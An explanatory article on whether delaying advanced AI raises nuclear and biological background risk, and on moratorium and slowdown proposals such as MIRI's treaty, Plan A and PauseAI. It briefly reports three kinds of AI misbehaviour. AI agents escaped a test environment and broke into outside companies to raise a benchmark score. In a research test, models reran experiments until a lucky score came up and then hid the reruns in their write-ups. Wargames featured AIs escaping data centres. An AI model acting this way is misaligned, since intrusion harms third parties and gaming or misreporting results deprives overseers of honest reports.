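# Nuclear, biological and other existential risks if advanced AI is delayed

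## What it means for advanced AI to be delayed

Delaying advanced AI would postpone the dangers of building it. It would also leave humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats, without the help a safe advanced AI might have given. Philosophers and risk researchers have argued since the early 2000s about how these effects compare. The argument moved into politics in 2026, when heads of AI companies and members of the US Congress began to call for slower development.

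Suppose that the United States, China and every other state able to build a superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task) sign a treaty in 2027 that forbids it, and that the treaty holds until 2047. Researchers gain twenty years to learn how to control such a system. Over the same period, nine states keep nuclear weapons, some of them ready to launch within minutes, and each year there is some chance that a crisis or false alarm leads to their use. Biologists keep making it cheaper to read, write and alter genomes, which helps vaccine makers and would also help anyone who wanted to build a more dangerous virus. Without the treaty, a superintelligence that did what people wanted might have designed vaccines faster or found a way for rivals to check each other's disarmament.

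Only part of the danger in those twenty years results from the treaty. Without it, the arsenals would still have existed, at least for a while, and AI might have made a war or an engineered plague more likely. The risk added by the delay is the difference between the nuclear, biological and other risk people would face with the treaty and the risk they would have faced without it. That difference is hard to estimate because it depends on what a superintelligence would have done about nuclear weapons and pathogens, and nobody has observed one.

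### Kinds of catastrophe and kinds of delay

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Background risk is the combined existential risk from everything except advanced AI. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. A nuclear war that killed two billion people could be a global catastrophe, and it would add to existential risk only through the chance that the survivors never recovered, or that they rebuilt a civilisation more likely to destroy itself. Someone who worries mainly about the deaths of people now alive will therefore weigh a delay differently from someone who worries mainly about extinction, even if they agree on how likely a nuclear war is.

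"AI delay" here means any long postponement of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A moratorium is a delay that governments impose by agreement or law, whether as a temporary pause or an open-ended ban. A stall is a delay that nobody chose, which happens when research plateaus, chips run short, or a catastrophe wrecks the chip industry.

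The people who write a moratorium can exempt AI that designs vaccines, fund pandemic defences in the meantime, and set an exit condition, a test that must be met before the moratorium ends. They also have to enforce it, possibly against a nuclear-armed state. A stall needs no enforcement, but it gives nobody the chance to prepare, and if a war caused it, the world is already worse off when the delay begins.

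### Risks that grow with waiting and risks that come with a step

The usual measure of a danger that persists from year to year is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate were 1 in 1,000, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, the chance of getting through one year would be 0.999, and the chance of getting through twenty would be 0.999^20, or about 0.98. A twenty-year delay would then carry about a 2% chance of catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 1 in 100, the chance would be about 18%. It is slightly less than 20% because each year's risk applies only if the earlier years passed without a catastrophe.

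The danger of a delay depends on its length and on how the hazard rate changes during it. If governments halved the 1-in-1,000 annual rate after the first ten years, for instance through arms control, the total risk over twenty years would fall from 2% to about 1.5%.

Some dangers do not fit this picture. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction that most later writers use, between state risks and transition risks, which he called step risks. A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a vulnerable condition, while a transition risk comes from taking a particular step. Asteroid impact is a state risk, since a species that stays on one planet for twice as long runs roughly twice the risk of being hit. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. A map of the mines would reduce the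 danger, but it may take time to draw.

Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the weapons and the procedures for launching them exist. It is also partly a transition risk, because a new technology that seemed to let one side destroy the other's missiles could make the years when it was introduced unusually tense.

Building superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. The danger lies in whether the first such systems do what people want, and a civilisation that gets through this safely does not face the same danger again every year. The risk depends on how well the builders understand what they are doing, so a delay might reduce it. The category does not fit perfectly here either. A world full of AI systems somewhat short of superintelligence faces a state risk, because any of them might be misused or get out of control. So does a world in which someone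 might secretly break a ban.

Part of the risk from engineered pandemics accumulates each year that many people can make a dangerous pathogen and few countries can stop one from spreading, and the yearly risk may grow as the skills spread. Another part may be limited to a temporary period in which the means of attack have arrived before the means of defence. The yearly risk falls if cleaner indoor air, early detection and fast vaccines catch up. Whether defences would catch up or fall further behind during twenty years without superintelligence is among the largest uncertainties in this comparison.

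On these definitions, a delay lowers existential risk if it reduces the transition risk of AI by more than it increases background risk. People who disagree about a moratorium often argue about one of these quantities when their disagreement is about the other.

### From "Astronomical Waste" to *The Precipice*

The case for patience goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argues that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could one day settle the galaxies around it, every second of delay forfeits an enormous number of lives that people could have lived there. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a million-year delay would forfeit only a small fraction of those potential lives, whereas extinction would forfeit all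 of them.

That figure holds only if the delay itself adds no danger. If the hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year is for existential catastrophe, about ten years of waiting cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety. By this reasoning, safety can still justify a long delay, but how long depends almost entirely on background risk.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. He saw a reason to want superintelligence before technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, because a well-behaved superintelligence could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He still thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on that part of the book, attributes this view largely to his judgement that the state risks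 of the world before AI are low compared with the step risk of AI. In the same post, a reader objects by citing the "Great Filter", the hypothesis that something stops nearly all civilisations before they spread through space. The reader argues that if this obstacle lies ahead of humanity and is something other than AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposed.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described the time since the first nuclear weapons as a period of heightened danger that will end either in catastrophe or in what he called existential security, a condition in which total existential risk is low and stays low. Ord rated the risk from AI well above that from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Yet on his account, postponing AI is not enough to make humanity safe, because the other risks keep accumulating until people reduce them too.

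In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless medicine improves radically, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He says in a note to the online version that he set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk. The paper therefore addresses a different question from the 2003 argument and does not refute it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and recalls how it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

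### Calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI, nuclear and biological risk, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

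During 2026 the AI laboratories' own staff took up the question of delay. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

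The signatories disagreed about a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites a Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but who signed because having a plan is better than responding to a crisis in a panic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, thought the wording far too soft. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes Soares's clause-by-clause criticism and Mowshowitz's own strong endorsement of the statement.

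Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. Under his proposal, training and technical progress would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it was. He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two". At the illustrative annual hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, two years of waiting carry a background risk of about 0.2%, so the objection from background risk is much weaker against his proposal than against a ban lasting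 decades. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call, but that senators of both parties expected Congress to do nothing.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the several bills and drafts before it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described their bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less sweeping proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft,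 would let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve some of these proposals' chances.

No moratorium is in force. The United States has a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its first deadline, for hiring outside auditors, is 31 December. Abroad, 22 countries declared in September that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it that same week (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Meanwhile, AI capabilities are rising fast. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and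 exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reported that by June, Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of the company's code.

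## Moratoria and slowdowns that governments could choose

The groups that want to slow or stop AI disagree about how long the delay should last and how capable AI should be in the meantime. Both choices affect how much nuclear and biological risk a delay would add. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI Futures Project and the campaign group PauseAI have published plans detailed enough to compare.

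### MIRI's open-ended halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and favour one they call "Off Switch and Halt". The Off Switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models, lasting until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades. They rate the risk of war under a Halt as low, but this rating covers only a war between great powers over AI, not the nuclear danger that would exist anyway.

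Six months later a MIRI team turned the Halt into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Existing models could stay in use, but further training of them would be limited to 10^23 operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would rule out training it again. The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Self-driving cars and other safe narrow AI would stay legal.

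The treaty would leave existing models in use, so it would freeze AI at roughly the level developers had reached when it took effect. That level rises each year without a treaty. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to restrict the use of models as well as their training. Their draft concentrates on training, a weakness that matters more now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

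The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and would try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft has no end date. It suggests conditions for ending the pause, including years of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always shorten it.

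In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a ban on the grounds that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. A ban based on this argument could not have a fixed end date, because it would have to last until the techniques or the understanding had changed.

### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

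Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

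AI keeps improving for much of that time. The two countries jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the consequences in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Economic output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have paid work. AI with effects on that scale is transformative, so Plan A barely delays transformative AI even though it delays superintelligence by ten years.

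The deal would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies. The pause at expert level would last until researchers, helped by very large numbers of expert-level AIs, had solved alignment, and could continue indefinitely if they failed.

Kokotajlo calls shutting down AI development now "Plan S". His main objection is that a shutdown would not last, and that development would resume at full speed when it collapsed. He also objects that a country that had stopped its own progress would have no way to stay ahead of a secret project elsewhere, and that everyone would forgo the benefits of expert-level AI. He concedes that supporters of Plan S may be right to expect better coordination than he does, and says he might switch if a shutdown proved more feasible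 and stable. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about what will be politically feasible, which he doubts anyone can forecast well. He says people in Washington know what is feasible now but not what will be feasible after AI has changed the world for a few more years.

### Slowing US companies alone

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options the US government could pursue without waiting for China. They vary in how much preparation they need.

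The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. A more durable rule would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for building more capable models. Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model in their own AI research until it was about nine months old, which would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The group recommends adopting only one of these two rules. It would prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company's work was to cause an existential catastrophe and the government keeping each company's risk below, for example, 1% a month.

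That would be a very high risk to permit. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. In a worked example, the group gives a similar figure, 40%, for the risk of an AI takeover under such a regime, compared with 75% at full speed. For anyone who accepts estimates that high, an extra year of exposure to nuclear war or pandemics is a small risk by comparison. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1% would weigh the delay quite differently.

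The United States could gain about a year by halting AI development alone. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but it expects that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin no later than when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start strict pacing now.

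Leaders of AI companies have moved towards similar ideas. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard, which is a voluntary exit condition (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dario Amodei has also written a second essay on pacing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement by AI among his principles for legislation.

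### PauseAI's limit at GPT-4

PauseAI (2024) proposes an international treaty, signed by every UN member, that would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developers can guarantee that it is safe. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act without waiting for the treaty. Narrow AI, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images, would be exempt. The ban would be permanent if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. Even a safe superintelligence could go ahead only under strong democratic control.

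The text dates from October 2024, and developers have long since surpassed GPT-4. If applied now, it would prevent them from training successors to today's models. It might also take some current models off the market, because an international agency would have to approve their deployment. PauseAI suggests that governments may eventually need to restrict the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limit advances in chip-making, chip design, and photonic and quantum computing. Limits on hardware would slow scientific computing unrelated to AI, whereas Scher and colleagues hope that the research limits they propose would do negligible damage outside AI.

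### What kind of world each plan leaves

| Plan | Length | AI capability in the meantime | Effect on other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt, as drafted by Scher and colleagues | No end date; possibly decades | About the level reached when it takes effect, plus new narrow AI | Other fields continue without stronger general AI |
| Plan A | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040; can be extended | Rises to the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then holds | Extremely fast growth, capped at one doubling of the economy a year |
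| US pacing, from the AI Futures Project | About a year if the United States acts alone | Keeps rising more slowly, except during a temporary pause | Small; customers keep their access to AI |
| PauseAI's treaty | Until developers can guarantee safety; possibly forever | GPT-4's level for newly trained general models | Possible limits on algorithms, chips and new kinds of computer |

The main contrast is between Plan A and the open-ended bans. Under a ban near today's level, society would still change, since Kokotajlo expects even today's models to change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. But people would face decades of nuclear and biological danger with nothing much stronger than those models and some narrow AI to help them. Under Plan A they would wait ten years, during which vast numbers of expert-level AIs would speed up medicine and, unless governments prevented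 it, weapons research.

At an illustrative hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, waiting thirty years carries a risk of about 3%, and waiting ten years about 1%. If the upheaval under Plan A tripled the hazard rate, the plan's ten years would also carry a risk of about 3%. If expert-level AI helped contain outbreaks and calm crises, the risk over those ten years could be well below 1%.

### Why a fixed limit on computation weakens

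Most of these plans would limit the computation used for training, because officials can count operations more easily than they can measure capability. But better algorithms get more capability out of each operation. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed limit of T operations allows models as capable as T × g^t operations would have produced at the start.

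Scher and colleagues use an estimate of g = 3, meaning that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would after four years allow capabilities that require 81 times as many operations today, and after ten years capabilities that require about 59,000 times as many. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the limit to 10^22 operations in a little over four years. MIRI's draft does not restrict developers below that level.

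The same trend would undermine the draft's rule on chips, which lets anyone run up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Working at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to train a model that takes 10^24 operations today. After four years of threefold annual gains, they could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

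This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. If the research restriction worked, g would fall towards 1 and the limit on training would remain about as strict as when it was set. The restriction might be enforceable, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. But even if g fell to 1.5 a year, half the estimated factor, what the limit allows would still grow about 58-fold in ten years.

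On 4 December 2026, Anthropic released new evidence about the computation behind frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to be useful. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that his colleague Sam McCandlish said these included models that had advanced the frontier, and warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable systems. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

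The disclosure shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated, although it does not measure g. In 2024 PauseAI used 10^25 operations as a marker for models beyond GPT-4. Two years later, models far better than GPT-4 need less than ten times that amount. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that this weakens treaties that depend on monitoring computation, including Plan A. Plan A calls for publishing AI research openly, assuming that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to exploit it. A reply points out that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10^26. A secret project would also need chips for both experiments and the final training run. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so the disclosure affects it less, but the same trend would weaken it during a ban lasting decades.

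### How long a moratorium might hold

Almost any slowdown builds up something that developers could use when it ends. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a limit on models' performance in pretraining leaves developers with unused algorithms, while a rule that diverts chips to customers leaves them with a compute overhang. Kokotajlo thinks that after a few years of Plan A, developers who broke the deal might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as at the start. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal. The researcher Tom Davidson would instead stop the construction of new data centres and let algorithms improve, so that anyone who broke the deal would first have to spend time building. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

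Larsen and colleagues argue that a slowdown is worthwhile unless the burst of progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. A sudden collapse of the slowdown would also be the worst outcome for background risk, because humanity would have lived through additional years of nuclear and biological danger and would then face the dangerous step of building superintelligence at greater speed.

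Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, gives several reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* to expect that a slowdown can last for decades at most. Arms-control treaties break down. The START and New START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. The planners expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and they calculated, before Anthropic's disclosure, that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to produce runaway AI progress. Cheaper training would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory.

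Alexander's remaining reason is background risk, which he expects to eventually outweigh the gains in AI safety. He guesses that this will happen in decades rather than centuries, but he gives no numbers for either danger.

Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will agree to the slowdown it proposes, or something like it. Even if they did, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. His group has also run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In several of them, leaders let the race run until an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, frightened them into shutting it down together, usually too late. The players were not heads of government, and most of the games started a few months before the automation of AI research, so the exercises are weak evidence about the odds of an earlier agreement.

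## Stalls that nobody chooses: plateaus, shortages and earlier catastrophes

Progress in AI could also stop without any government deciding to stop it. As of late 2026, a general plateau does not look close. But a war could cut off the supply of chips, and measurements of AI progress cannot be used to predict whether that will happen.

### A technical plateau

AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power, researchers find better algorithms and, increasingly, AI systems do part of the research. Progress would stop only if all three weakened at about the same time.

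Returns to scale have not run out. Published curves from Anthropic and OpenAI show that pretraining loss is still falling at both companies. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent gains in capabilities, so a plateau would also require new algorithmic ideas to run out. But pretraining loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from that stage.

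The nonprofit evaluator METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

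A few months of fast or slow progress can mislead even specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were far too conservative and explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure is close to her January guess, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

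The best evidence for a coming slowdown concerns work that a computer cannot check. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success, which is available in programming and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in those two fields and warned that the speed-up might not be general. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

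In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could make an original discovery. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably memorised the human paper did better but still fell short, so implementing ideas, as well as having them, seems to be a bottleneck. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

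Performance inside the AI companies also falls short of the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's internal data that its models can complete tasks of about 12 minutes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend to September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long. Critics have objected that Naam's conversion between measures may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's agents do much better by a looser standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both results can be right if models often complete long tasks but cannot yet do so reliably.

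Unreliable models can still speed up research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat this as their main reason for expecting an AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

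Whether such a speed-up lasts depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research produces better models. In a simple version, with the number of chips fixed, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles what AI can contribute to research. If that contribution less than doubles, progress continues but slows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold AI research back. He still thinks this shortage could slow the loop later, and that some better algorithms might appear only at larger scales of training.

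A general plateau in the next few years therefore looks unlikely. A partial one is easier to imagine, in which models keep improving at programming and mathematics but remain poor at judgement and open-ended research. Nobody could predict how long either kind would last, because it would end when someone had the right idea. In the two "AI winters", which began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, funding and interest stayed low for much of a decade. A future plateau might end abruptly, because companies that had kept buying chips to serve their customers would have built up a compute overhang.

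Existing models would remain in use during a stall, and people would keep finding new uses for them, including harmful ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of society's transformation. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, transformative AI could arrive late even without a plateau, and some of the help it might give against pandemics would also be late.

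A plateau in AI progress would change the other risks less than any other cause of delay would. Nuclear-armed states would have the same weapons and quarrels, and might feel less pressure to win an AI race. Vaccine researchers and anyone trying to design a pathogen would keep the AI tools they already had.

### Chips, electricity and money

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that rate continues, growth in the total stock will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

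AI would probably keep improving even if the stock of chips stopped growing. Suppose that computing power for training grows by a factor of 3.3 each year and that algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty. Effective computation then grows about tenfold a year. Without new chips, better algorithms would still triple it each year, a little under half the former pace on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown could be greater, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

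Epoch AI's 2024 study "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" is still the most detailed public estimate of the physical limits on AI training. It concludes that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, with electricity and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. That is roughly 2,000 times the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Physical limits alone are therefore unlikely to halt training this decade.

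Shortages will probably raise the price of AI before they stall its development. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company that sells more of its capacity to customers has less for research. Electricity is scarce mainly in particular places. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would use just under 3% by 2030. The world can generate that much, but a single large site may wait years for a grid connection, transformers or gas turbines.

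Export controls create a shortage for one country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies. Such rules can slow Chinese developers without delaying the first superintelligence, if an American company builds it.

AI development could run short of money before it runs short of electricity. In the podcast interview *Dylan Patel*, the chip analyst Patel (2026) expects total investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and he and his interviewer discuss whether the borrowing could set off a government debt crisis. Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were growing more fearful by October. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares,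 fell 5.5%, which Reuters attributed to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible new obstacles to building data centres. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

Both views may be right over different periods. If AI companies spent a hypothetical $1 trillion a year and doubled that annually, after four years they would be spending $16 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current world output. Spending cannot keep doubling for much longer than that unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. If it doesn't, the growth of computing power would slow around the end of the decade, even without a crash.

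A market crash could bring the slowdown forward, but the existing hardware would remain. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak, but internet use kept growing and companies went on using the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips lose their value much faster than cable, so a long slump would matter more for AI. A few years of slower progress seems a reasonable guess. Existing AI would stay available, possibly at lower prices. Non-AI risks would rise somewhat if a recession led governments to cut spending on public health or brought more aggressive leaders to power.

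### A war over Taiwan

The most serious threat to chip supplies is military. The chipmaker TSMC, which manufactures processors for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's competitors, has concentrated its most advanced factories in Taiwan. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips. New factories elsewhere have since reduced that share, but not enough to replace Taiwan's output.

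China could stop Taiwan's chip factories with a blockade, without bombing them. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and its reserves of liquefied natural gas, the largest source of its electricity, would last less than two weeks in a blockade. Replacing the factories would take years. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024, even with experienced engineers from Taiwan and peacetime supply chains. After a war, rebuilding Taiwan's full capacity elsewhere could easily take a decade.

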